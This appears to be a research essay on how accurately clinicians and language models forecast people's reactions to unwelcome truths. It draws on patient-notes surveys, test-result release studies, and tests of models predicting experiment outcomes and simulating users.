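If the staff had been too pessimistic, their fears should have fallen while their hopes held steady or rose. Both fell, possibly in part because the second survey, unlike the first, let people answer "I do not know". Many had good reason to choose it, since 41.5% said that none of their patients had ever talked about what was in their notes. If all of those people had chosen it, the 33.5% would be about 57% of the staff who had an opinion, almost exactly the share who had originally expected more worry. The surveys were anonymous, so nobody can match each person's answers to check this.

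Staff are better placed to report what happens to them than what their patients feel. Before the change, 68.7% expected most patients who read their notes to get in touch with questions. Afterwards, only 5.5% said that patients did so at least once a month, and 46.8% knew of no patient who had done so at all. The two questions differ, though, and perhaps few patients were reading their notes, since the region had told them little about the service and did not email them when a new note appeared. Staff who feared giving offence were right to a limited extent. Beforehand, 44.5% were at least moderately concerned about it, and afterwards 45.8% had met at least one patient who was offended, though most of those staff had met no more than three.

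The staff may also have prevented some of the distress they predicted. Before the change, 61% of psychologists were concerned that they would write less candid notes, and 62% later said that they did. Among doctors, the corresponding figures were 61% and 38%. If staff toned down the passages most likely to upset people, then patients' reactions are weak evidence of how they would have reacted to the notes staff would otherwise have written. An assistant that softens its answers whenever it expects distress would make its forecasts hard to check for the same reason.

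### What patients reported

Patients themselves report much less worry. Walker, Leveille and colleagues (2019), in *OpenNotes After 7 Years*, surveyed patients at three American health systems that had shared notes for years. Of more than 22,000 who had read at least one note, 4.8% said reading notes made them more worried, and 3.3% reported being very confused (8 or more on a scale from 0 to 10). About 70% said reading notes was very important for feeling in control of their care. Blease, Torous and Hägglund (2020), in *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?*, looked for cases in which shared notes had harmed a patient and found none, although such cases might never be published.

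Only 21.7% of the patients invited to take part replied, and people whom a note had upset may have been less willing to answer, so the true share who became more worried may be higher than the survey found. But even if people who did not reply had become more worried three times as often as those who did, the overall share would be only about 12%. Some clinicians had opted out of sharing, and the others could block individual notes, so patients may never have seen the most upsetting ones. Walker and colleagues also left out anyone who had been reading notes for a week or less, which might have excluded people who gave up after a bad first experience.

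An average can also hide differences between places. *Technology-Assisted Patient Access to Clinical Information* reports on the earlier pilot at the same three systems. Doctors there had worried about alarming patients needlessly, and at the end 99% of them wanted to continue. At one of the sites, 14% of patients found their notes confusing.

Psychiatric patients might react more strongly, as the Swedish staff feared. *Experiences of Patients With Mental Health Issues Having Web-Based Access* (Moll, Myreteg and Rexhepi, 2024) analysed a 2016 Swedish survey that included 504 people with mental health conditions. These patients rated the statement that access was good for them at 4.78 out of 5, compared with 4.86 among other patients. However, only 154 of the 504 lived in regions that had opened psychiatric notes, and the survey reached people through the login page, so it missed anyone who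 had stopped logging in. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* cites two small studies in which 8 to 9% of patients took some offence at their mental health notes. One included only patients whom clinicians had judged suitable, and the other covered only psychotherapy notes, so the rate among all psychiatric patients could be higher.

### Why 58% and 5% do not make a calibration score

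The Swedish figure of 58.1% is a share of clinicians and the American figure of 4.8% is a share of patients, so they can't be compared as a prediction and its outcome. No clinician in the Swedish survey said that 58% of patients would worry.

The survey does put limits on what the staff believed. Someone who agreed that a majority would worry more presumably expected a figure between 50% and 100%, and someone who disagreed expected one between 0% and 50%. The lowest average forecast that fits these answers is

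0.581 × 50% + 0.419 × 0% ≈ 29%

and the highest is

0.581 × 100% + 0.419 × 50% ≈ 79%

So, depending on how their answers are read, the average member of staff could have expected anywhere from about 3 in 10 to about 8 in 10 patients to worry. Even the lower figure is six times the American result, so the staff were much too pessimistic if Swedish psychiatric patients reacted as American outpatients did. But nobody asked Skåne's patients the same question, and psychiatric patients in Sweden may well worry more than general patients in Boston, Seattle and rural Pennsylvania.

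Other surveys of doctors are even further from being forecasts. *Anticipated Benefits and Concerns of Sharing Hospital Outpatient Visit Notes With Patients* (Janssen, Venema-Taat and Medlock, 2021) asked Dutch hospital doctors to tick their concerns about sharing notes, and 85.7% ticked that the patient would be worried. A doctor could tick that box while thinking of only one patient in a hundred. Several gave the example of a patient who reads that the doctor is considering cancer or motor neurone disease, when the doctor thinks either is very unlikely and only wants to keep it in mind.

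To measure calibration, researchers would have to ask each clinician for the probability that a particular patient will be more worried a week after reading a particular note, then compare these forecasts with what the patients report. The same data would measure discrimination, or how well clinicians can tell which patients will worry. This matters at least as much as calibration to a doctor deciding what to tell a particular patient. A clinician who says that "patients will worry" may be wrong about most patients and still be good at spotting the few who will.

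### Test results before the doctor calls

Test results are a harder case than notes, since they can contain bad news that nobody has yet discussed with the patient. *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey with 8,139 respondents at four American medical centres, in which 96% of patients wanted their results immediately. Among those whose results were not normal, 95.3% still wanted future results straight away. Most of this group said they were no more worried after seeing the result, though 16.5% said they were more worried, compared with 5.0% of those with normal results.

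All the respondents had used the online portal, and only 18.8% of those invited replied, so people who dislike learning results this way are probably underrepresented. The gap between 16.5% and 5.0% also comes more from the news itself than from how it was delivered, since patients who hear of an abnormal result by telephone worry too.

In *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results* (October 2026), Suresh, Steitz and colleagues asked 13,898 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center how anxious they were before and after viewing their results. While waiting, 28.0% had been at least somewhat worried. After looking, 4.6% were more anxious than before, and most of the rest were less anxious or felt the same. But patients answered both questions after seeing their results, so the "before" figure relies on memory. The results may have changed how they remembered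 the wait, making it seem worse than it was after good news and calmer after bad news.

Unlike the 2023 survey, this one found no clear link between abnormal results and increased anxiety. The two surveys identified abnormal results differently, which may explain this. In 2023 patients reported whether a result was normal, and a frightened patient may be more inclined to say that it wasn't. Suresh and colleagues used the medical record, where two-thirds of patients had at least one abnormal result in the previous 45 days. Many of these were presumably only slightly outside the usual range, and a patient might not notice them.

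Tests that could diagnose cancer were the exception, raising the odds of increased anxiety by a factor of 1.55. Applied to the overall rate of 4.6%, that gives about 7%. This is probably too low for the patient with the biopsy report, because it covers everyone who had such a test, most of whom may have had good news. The study also suggests that patients who were already anxious while waiting were more likely to feel worse afterwards. But this compares anxious and calm people who all looked at their results, so it doesn't give an assistant a reason to say nothing to an anxious user. Anxious people who are kept waiting stay anxious. Of the patients who did feel worse, 79.5% still planned to view their next results immediately.

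But a smaller study published a week later had mixed results. In *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release*, Bell, Pipito and colleagues (2026) surveyed 153 people who had taken genetic tests for inherited cancer risk at the University of Pennsylvania. Each had chosen beforehand whether to see the result immediately or hear from a professional first. All 40 who chose to hear from a professional said they would do so again. Of the 113 who chose immediate release, only 20 (18%) said they would again want to see the result before any professional had reviewed it.

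The surveys offered different choices, so this result does not necessarily contradict the 96%. The genetics patients could ask for a portal result with a message from their provider, and this was the most popular option overall. They usually had not had that option the first time. Patients who prefer an immediate result to a delayed one may like an explained result better than either. This is a reason for an assistant to explain the result, which the portal did not do.

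One of Bell and colleagues' participants, whose father had died of pancreatic cancer, misread the result as a dangerous mutation and "spiraled". The participant messaged the genetic counsellor, who called within the hour to explain that the finding was not significant. Among people who did test positive, 6 of the 12 who saw the result online first felt a good or great deal of anxiety, compared with 3 of the 14 who heard from a professional. The difference is 29 percentage points, with a standard error of about 18, so the true difference could be very large or zero. Most of the patients had also chosen how they got their results, and only 11.2% of those invited replied.

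### Predicting which message will persuade

These cases all concerned how bad the reaction would be, but an assistant that has decided to tell someone the truth must also predict which way of saying it will work best. Political campaigners make this kind of prediction for a living. Broockman and colleagues (2024) compared practitioners' predictions with the results of experiments on real campaign messages and found that the practitioners did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade people.

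People have trouble predicting which campaign messages will win more votes. This is only indirect evidence about reactions to honesty, because campaign messages are meant to persuade and may not be true. But the problem is worse than general pessimism, because adjusting all the forecasts upward wouldn't help people tell which messages work better. Experience doesn't seem to help either, perhaps because a campaign that sends out one message never learns how many votes another would have won.

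### Why people expect the worst

Part of the explanation may be that forecasters focus on the moment of telling. In research that Kim (2022) presented on a conference poster, people said when, if ever, each item on a list of possible good and bad effects of honesty would occur. They expected the bad effects to come sooner than the good ones. For example, a doctor with bad news can easily picture the patient's immediate distress. It is harder to picture the better-informed decision she makes three weeks later, or her anger if the doctor doesn't tell her and she finds out that he knew.

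People also underestimate how well others cope, because they forget that people explain bad news to themselves, make plans, talk to friends and get used to it. Psychologists call this "immune neglect", by analogy with the immune system. A forecaster who makes this mistake may predict the first hour correctly and be badly wrong about the following month. But someone who is alone or already very depressed may have fewer of these ways to cope, so a pessimistic forecast may be more accurate for them.

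Speakers and listeners may also pay attention to different things. Epley et al. (2023) review research on kind acts, such as offering help, and find that people underestimate how well others will respond to them. One reason is that the person acting worries about doing it competently, while the recipient notices the warmth behind it. A friend with bad news may rehearse the wording for days, but the listener may remember only that the friend came round to say it. This explanation may apply less to an AI system. If users don't believe that a program cares about them, they may mind its clumsy wording more than they would a friend's.

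These errors can be convenient for the people who make them. Le and Chopik note that people avoid honesty partly to escape an unpleasant conversation and to protect how others see them. They also mention doctors' fear of looking incompetent and lack of time to explain things properly. "It would only upset her" is a more comfortable reason for silence than "I don't want to be there when she hears it". When a hospital survey asks staff what patients will feel, the answers may therefore also reflect what the staff would rather not deal with. The Swedish staff, for example, expected more questions and longer appointments as well as more worry.

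Mistaken forecasts can last because people rarely test them. People who avoid honesty never discover whether their fears were justified, according to an essay from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS). A doctor who withholds a prognosis from patients who seem fragile sees only how the robust ones react. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, meaning that outcomes are recorded only for cases in which someone made a particular decision. Even when doctors do tell patients the truth, they are more likely to hear from a patient who is offended than from one who reads the note and understands it without being upset.

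## How well language models predict average reactions

Almost nobody records how accurately doctors predict patients' reactions. Language models are easier to test because researchers can ask them to predict the results of hundreds of completed experiments. Most of these tests measure how well a model predicts a message's average effect on a group's answers or actions. In one test on 70 survey experiments, a model ranked messages by their effect about as well as pooled human forecasts did. It was worse at predicting how large the effects would be, and a decision to withhold information depends on their size.

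### How a simulated experiment works

A simulated experiment follows the plan of a real one, with a language model answering for the participants. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used this procedure for messages about climate change:

1. They described a person to the model. One profile was a 39-year-old American man with a college education and conservative views on social issues. He owned a washing machine and a freezer, and believed that 51% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are changing the climate.
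2. If the person belonged to a group that received a message, they added its text. For the comparison group they left it out.
3. They asked the model to answer the survey questions, in numbers, as that person would.
4. They repeated this for every participant, averaged the answers in each group, and subtracted the comparison group's average from the other.

Errors distort the estimated effect only if they differ between the two groups, and then even small ones can distort it badly, as in the invented example of missed appointments. A model that overstates everyone's anxiety by 15 points, whether or not they see the message, gets the effect exactly right, but a developer who checks only whether simulated answers look lifelike would probably reject it.

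### Seventy survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Willer and colleagues published a large test of this method in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, which together measured 469 effects on 119,330 participants. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to simulate the answers in each condition, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

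GPT-4's predicted effects were strongly correlated with the actual effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues with a slightly different set of effects, reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that predicted and actual effects fell on a perfect straight line. The correlation was also high for studies that had not been published or posted online by the time GPT-4's training data ended (0.90 in the earlier version), so any memory of results from training can't be the main explanation.

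GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which is a demanding standard because averaging many people's guesses cancels out much of their individual error. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the study, notes that combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone, which suggests that people and the model make partly different mistakes. The model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples than for others.

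A smaller test gave a similar result. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked GPT-4 and 119 human experts to forecast one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts, and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor.

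However, GPT-4's predicted effects in the *Nature* study were too large, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. A correlation cannot reveal this, because it measures only how closely the predictions follow a straight line and ignores how steep the line is. Here is an invented example, in which an assistant predicts how many extra patients in every hundred will miss their next appointment if it tells them something:

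| What the assistant tells them | True increase (percentage points) | Predicted increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The test needs repeating | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| The growth is harmless but needs watching | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| The treatment has a serious side effect | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| The growth may be cancer | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| The cancer has spread | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The assistant's predictions have a correlation of 0.98 with the true figures and rank the five items correctly. But every predicted harm is too large, and on average the predictions are twice the true figures. If the assistant withholds any item that it expects to keep away more than 3 patients in 100, it will withhold the last three, although none of the five actually keeps that many away. Adding 4 points to every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged but make the assistant withhold all five.

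A campaigner can still choose the better of two slogans despite this error, because doubling both effects doesn't change their order. But the error matters to an assistant deciding whether the harm of telling someone the truth outweighs the benefit, because that decision depends on the size of the effects. Halving each prediction in the table would bring all five within 0.2 points of the truth, but the assistant would have to know to divide by two. That factor comes from American survey experiments and may be quite different for frightened patients. A sample of real people's answers can help correct the predictions. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), answers from a quarter of the participants halved the error in estimated effects.

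Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions for 15 megastudies, very large experiments that test many interventions at once. Across 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. This is possibly because the interventions in a megastudy usually aim at the same outcome, so their effects are similar and hard to rank. An assistant choosing between several ways of telling a patient about the same biopsy would also be comparing similar options, so the lower correlations are probably the better guide to how well it would do.

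One part of the study came close to forecasting backfire by testing whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to have a COVID vaccine. Bickley discusses this as a danger, since a propagandist could use a model to pick out the most damaging posts even if the model refused to write any. The same ability would be useful to an assistant trying to avoid harm. But the study measured only what people said they intended to do, and a model can pick out the most damaging posts without being able to estimate how much damage they cause.

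### The same messages in 62 countries

Li and Ji measured the size of the errors. Their main data came from an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 interventions about climate change or to no intervention. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and behaviour, using a task through which participants could get up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji put all three measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

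Li and Ji compared three language models with two simple regressions, which are formulas that predict a person's answers from facts such as age, education and politics. The language models predicted individual answers nearly as well as the regressions, missing by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, compared with 23.0 to 23.7 for the regressions. But when Li and Ji estimated the effects by subtracting one group's predicted answers from the other's, the language models missed by 8.7 to 9.4 points and the regressions by only 4.3 to 4.4.

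| Average error in the predicted effect (points) | Regressions | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 3.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Policy support | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Tree planting | 7.0 to 7.2 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 8.4 |

The meaning of this result depends on what data the regressions used. The paper's supplement describes them as using only people's backgrounds, fitted to all the participants together. Such a regression includes no information about which message each person saw. Since random assignment gives every group a similar mix of people, the regression would predict almost the same average for each group, and so almost no effect. In that case, always predicting almost no effect would have given about half the error of the language models.

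According to the methods section, however, Li and Ji fitted a separate regression for each group. Those regressions would have used data from people who had already seen the message, which the language models mostly lacked. They would then be much harder to beat than a forecast that always predicts no effect, and losing to them would be a less serious failure. The size of the errors doesn't show which description is right.

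Part of every error in the table comes from the experiment itself. With 62 countries and 12 groups in each, a group had about 80 people on average. Individual answers about belief missed the regression by 15.3 points, so chance alone would make the measured effect in one country differ from the true effect by roughly

15.3 × √(2/80) ≈ 2.4 points

Even a perfect forecaster would therefore have an error of about 2.4 points on belief, not far below the regressions' 3.0. If the regressions did predict almost no effect, the true effects were typically only about 2 points. Doubling a 2-point effect adds only 2 points of error, so the language models' errors of 6.5 to 12.5 points must reflect larger mistakes than the doubling in the *Nature* study.

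The models are one likely reason. All three were small, cheap versions, and Li and Ji say that larger or newer ones might do better. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) offers some general support for this. It repeated tests behind 50 widely cited claims about language models, using 20 models released up to September 2026, and found that 44% of the claimed effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of the effects that disappeared were failures at particular tasks, such as arithmetic in bases other than 10 or finding a fact in a long text. Those that persisted mostly involved preferences and judgement, which may be closer to what predicting a reaction requires.

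The models' accuracy also varied between experiments. In a 12-country study of ways to protect people against climate disinformation, the language models' predictions of the effects were off by 26.5 points with a plain prompt. But in a 27-country study in which researchers told people about the scientific consensus on climate change, the error was only 3.2 points, and the models did about as well as the regressions.

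Changing the prompt did not reliably improve predictions, and the usual way of choosing a prompt made predictions of an intervention's effect worse. Li and Ji tested several prompts on people who had received no intervention and looked for those that best reproduced individual answers. The best one showed the model real answers from six similar people. It reduced individual errors to between 22.8 and 25.0 points but increased the error in the predicted effect for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Claude 3 Haiku's error in the predicted effect rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

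Another prompt had the model first work out the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation, then answer. It didn't consistently improve individual answers, but it cut the overall error in the effects to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. A company choosing between these prompts would probably have picked the wrong one, because it has plenty of records of how users respond but seldom has experiments showing how they would have responded to something else.

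### Why behaviour was harder to predict than attitudes

Two of the three models made their largest errors when predicting tree planting. The raw errors exaggerate how much worse they did there, because the regressions were also worst at tree planting, where people's scores varied much more. GPT-4o-mini's error was 2.0 times as large as the regressions' for tree planting and 2.6 times as large for belief. Claude 3 Haiku's was 1.2 times as large for tree planting and 4.1 times as large for belief.

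Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with GPT-4o-mini in which Li and Ji changed the messages. One original message said that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming, mainly because of human activity. A reversed version blamed natural cycles instead. The reversal reduced the model's overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.5 points, as expected if the model was responding to the argument. For tree planting, reversing the message lowered the overestimate by 1.3 points, but removing its persuasive content raised it by 3.5. The predicted behaviour changed, but not in a way that made sense given what the message argued.

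GPT-4o-mini seems to have predicted behaviour partly from attitudes. Among the real participants, people with stronger beliefs about climate change were only slightly more likely to work for trees (a correlation of 0.11). In the simulated answers, the correlation was 0.39 with the plain prompt and 0.75 when the model reasoned about values first. Predictions that assume worry leads to action will be wrong for the many people who worry about the climate but won't do a dull task for it, perhaps because they are busy or the task seems pointless.

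With the biopsy report, this would repeat the assistant's mistake of treating panic and a missed appointment as the same outcome. A model might also make the opposite error and expect a patient to attend because she understands the diagnosis and accepts the need for treatment, overlooking that she has no one to look after her children that day.

Telling the model about the gap between attitudes and behaviour didn't reliably make its predictions more accurate. Li and Ji added a sentence saying that behaviour often changes less, or more slowly, than views do, because of habit, cost and social circumstances. The error in predicting tree planting fell by 2.1 points for the message about scientists, barely changed for a message about what other people are doing, and rose by 8.1 points for an exercise in which people wrote to themselves from the future. Li and Ji suggest that the models do not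 capture how a particular intervention leads to action, so a general warning can't supply that knowledge.

### Predicting field experiments

Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, such as whether they take a job or give to charity, so they are a better test of predicted behaviour. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) gathered 276 field experiments from leading economics journals, with 1,261 conclusions in total. Claude 3 Opus, a language model, extracted the design and findings from each paper and wrote two false versions of every finding, one with the direction reversed and one reporting no relationship. A GPT model then read the design and picked one of the three versions.

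The model was right 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. This is good, but random guessing may be too low a baseline. Journals are more likely to publish experiments that found an effect, so "no relationship" was presumably seldom the correct answer, and a model that never chose it would only have had to decide between a positive and a negative relationship. An assistant forecasting reactions can't ignore the possibility of no effect, because telling people a particular fact will often make no difference to what they do.

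The test also covered only the direction of each effect. Chen and colleagues removed any numbers from the conclusions, so that "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income". A model could therefore score perfectly while predicting that a disclosure would be disastrous when its actual effect was only very slightly negative.

Chen and colleagues asked the model each question several times. It got 71% of the conclusions right almost every time and 18% wrong almost every time, and it had particular trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. An assistant that treats its own consistency as a reason for confidence may therefore be misled. It could ask itself ten times whether a patient will panic, get the same answer each time, and still be wrong.

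Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested how well language models predict the size of effects and judge their own uncertainty. Vivalt gave the models plans that researchers had written in advance, then compared the models' forecasts of 3,068 effects from 39 papers with results that came out after the models' training data ended. The models also gave a range for each effect, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which should contain the real result 80% of the time. The ranges came close to this, and they were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

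This is the most encouraging evidence that a model can identify its unreliable forecasts, although it is weaker than 3,068 independent tests would be. Each paper contributed about 79 effects on average, and a model that misinterprets an experiment will tend to get many of its effects wrong. A range can also be correct but too wide to be useful. A forecast that an explanation will change missed appointments by between 4 points fewer and 9 points more may well be right, but it doesn't help the assistant decide whether to tell the patient.

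### Training a model on past experiments

General-purpose models learn about people mostly from what people write. Researchers can add to this by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of the task. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled 2.9 million individual responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and fine-tuned models on them.

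They then tested the models on studies not used in training. Their best model, a trained version of the fairly small Qwen2.5-14B, matched the spread of human answers 36% better than it had before training and 15% better than GPT-4o did. When the training included some of a study's conditions, the match on its other conditions improved by 71%. An assistant's developer could do the same by running a small experiment on a few ways of explaining a result, training the model on the responses, and using it to predict how people would respond to other explanations.

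But these figures measure how closely simulated answers resemble real ones within each condition, and Li and Ji's results are a reason not to assume that the predicted differences between conditions improved as much. For instance, a model might learn that Americans seldom choose the lowest point on a seven-point scale, which would make its answers more realistic in both conditions without changing the difference between them. Li and Ji did not fine-tune any models, but they recommend training on experimental data as one next step.

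### Forecasting events in the world

Language models have also become good at forecasting events unrelated to how people react to messages. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports how well recent models predicted whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed, as about 75% were. Predicting that base rate for every trial would have given a Brier score of 0.193. Versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini scored between 0.101 and 0.130, which is much better. Some of this may be memory, since a model may have read how a trial ended.

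DeepSeek, a Chinese model, scored 0.223, which was worse than the base rate. It gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Standard recalibration lowered its score to 0.148, so its forecasts contained useful information that the extreme probabilities had obscured.

A model could predict average reactions very well and still be poor at forecasting the effect of telling someone the truth. Claude's average forecast for the trials was 65.8%, almost 10 points too low, but it easily beat the base rate because it was so good at separating trials that would finish from those that wouldn't. If a 10-point error affected the forecast of a patient's reaction when the assistant tells her the truth, but not the forecast of her reaction when it doesn't, the error would be five times the size of a 2-point effect. Even asking the same question again typically moved a model's forecast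 for a trial by about 2 points, although averaging several answers would remove most of that variation.

Forecasters of public events also have more data to learn from than forecasters of private reactions. Newspapers and registries record how elections and trials turned out, and a model can read thousands of these outcomes. Private reactions to bad news mostly go unrecorded, and no record shows how the same person would have reacted if they hadn't been told.

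Models may also copy human errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts with those of people on Metaculus, a website where the public predicts future events. The models tended to err in the same direction as people on the same kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.87 across topics. If this also applies to conversations, a model could inherit the human habit of expecting honesty to go badly. But the errors were similar only for human forecasts made before ChatGPT existed. For later forecasts the correlation was −0.28, so the earlier match may have been partly chance.

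### How close these tests come to unwelcome truths

Few of these experiments involved telling people something true that they would rather not hear. Ashokkumar and colleagues selected experiments for their design and representative samples, regardless of the message. The field experiments covered subjects such as discrimination in hiring, rewards for students and household finances. Cancer trials were the only medical subject among the forecasting tests, and those forecasts were about whether a trial would finish, not how patients would react to the results.

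The climate experiment comes closer. One intervention gave people scientific facts about the effects of climate change in what the researchers called a "doom and gloom" style. Another told participants what share of people in their own country considered climate change a global emergency, which might have been unwelcome to anyone who had assumed that most people agreed with them. But neither intervention concerned the reader's own body or family, and the three outcomes that Li and Ji used did not include distress. Even perfect predictions of those outcomes would not show whether a model can tell when a true statement will frighten someone.

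*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used an experiment that more closely resembles correcting a user. Its 522 participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw only the headlines, while others also saw an AI system's accuracy label, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". A reader who liked a headline might well have resented being told it was wrong.

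Among the human participants, seeing labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in ratings. In GPT-5.2's simulated ratings, it accounted for about 0.2%. The model also predicted fairly well which headlines and political groups would show the largest changes, with a correlation of 0.86. Llama 3.2, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had a correlation of 0.72, but labels accounted for 16.8% of the variation in its ratings, more than fifty times the human figure. Part of this gap could be because its ratings varied less than people's for other reasons. GPT-5.2's success suggests that some of the exaggeration in earlier studies came from using weak models.

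Even so, this test was about belief in news headlines, and an AI system assigned the labels, some of which may have been wrong. A developer who relied on the test for medical results would have to assume that a model that imitates people well in one setting will do so in another. Hullman and colleagues classify this reasoning as heuristic, and give the example of researchers who use a model to study human trust in general because it successfully reproduced trust games.

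Researchers could use existing experiments to test forecasts of reactions to disclosure more directly. In the vaccine study by Petersen and colleagues, candid information about drawbacks lowered acceptance of the vaccine but raised trust in the health authorities, compared with vague reassurance. A model that based its forecast only on the news being bad would probably predict a fall in both. Because the study dates from 2021, its result may be in a model's training data. A fairer test would use a new experiment of the same kind and record the model's forecast for each outcome before anyone saw the data.

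## How well a model predicts one person's reaction to its own words

Even if a model correctly predicts the average effect of explaining biopsy reports, it can't work out from that average what to say to a woman who has just pasted in hers. The explanation might lead her to stay at home or to go to the clinic.

To do better, the model needs facts that change the effect of telling her, and these are not always the facts that predict the outcome. If she has no car, she is more likely to miss the appointment whether or not the assistant explains the report, so Y(1) and Y(0) rise together and the difference between them barely changes. Knowing about the car therefore helps the assistant predict her absence but not the effect of its own words. If her mother died after ignoring a similar letter, however, a clear explanation may make her go.

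Finding out which facts matter in this way takes far more people than measuring an average effect. Suppose a trial tells half of its N patients the truth and measures distress in all of them, and individual scores have a standard deviation of s. The estimated average effect has a standard error of 2s/√N. If half the patients are anxious and half are calm, researchers can compare the effect in the two groups by subtracting one estimate from the other, but the result has a standard error of 4s/√N. Matching the precision of the average effect therefore takes four times as many patients. If the difference between the groups is half the size of the average effect, detecting it as reliably takes sixteen times as many.

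Models also produce less variety than people do. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rated how strongly words and pictures conveyed emotions such as fear and sadness. For the five basic emotions, its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. But across twenty runs, every model's ratings of a given item varied less than people's did. That is unsurprising if the twenty "participants" were one model answering repeatedly, but an assistant would face the same problem. An average fear rating of 3 out of 5 could mean that almost everyone rated the word 3, or that half rated it 1 and the rest rated it 5.

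A forecast for one person also depends on what that person already knows and why the news would hurt. Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025), in *TactfulToM*, tested this kind of reasoning with 100 invented conversations in which someone tells a white lie and only some of the others know the truth. All nine models did substantially worse than people. The models could often track who knew what, but had trouble using that information to explain why the speaker had lied. They date from early 2025 or before, so current models may do better.

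### Simulated users are too easy to please

Before sending a reply, an assistant could try it out on a user simulator, a language model that plays the part of a human user. The simulator's answer would be a rough forecast of the user's reaction. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how lifelike such answers are. They gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, all with the same AI agent.

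The simulators were too cooperative. They volunteered details that people left out, and when something went wrong they tended to try another approach politely, whereas people were more likely to complain or blame the agent. The figures for GPT-4o show the pattern:

| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| were short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| were polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
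| switched to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, so the simulators made it look better than it was. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it overestimated how human-like they had found the agent by 55% of the rating scale. An assistant that relied on a simulator like this would underestimate how much an evasive or clumsy answer annoys people.

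Zhou and colleagues scored each simulated behaviour against the human one with

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human figure. GPT-4o's politeness scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. After combining such scores with measures of task success and user ratings, the best simulator reached 76.0, compared with 92.7 when the researchers compared groups of people with one another.

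A simulator could score 100 and still fail to predict how individuals react. If 15.3% of its messages were polite, it would match the human figure exactly, even if every polite message came where the human was furious. The measure of frustration is also rough, because it counts words and phrases anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The participants were acting and had no real flight to miss, so real customers might be angrier and the gap between simulators and people wider.

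Zhou and colleagues used their findings to rewrite one simulator's instructions to ask for more realism, then tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Generally more capable models weren't reliably better simulators either, except within OpenAI's GPT series.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) avoided the acting problem by starting from real conversations in which people had asked a chatbot for help with coding or writing. They gave 24 simulators the same goals as the real users. A language model then described how each real and simulated user behaved, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 types and compared how common each type was in the two groups. Their measure of the gap is 0 when both groups have the same mix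 of types.

Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator on coding, differed from real users by 0.246 there and by 0.466 on writing. Simulators imitated what people asked for better than how they talked. Mixing simulators with different habits came closer to real users, which suggests that each one covers only some of the ways people behave.

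One simulator, HumanLM-opinion, did about as well as the best models on coding in this study but scored only 46.9 in the customer-service test. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low score to specialised simulators' trouble with complex role-play instructions. So a developer can't assume that a simulator that imitates programmers well will also imitate patients well.

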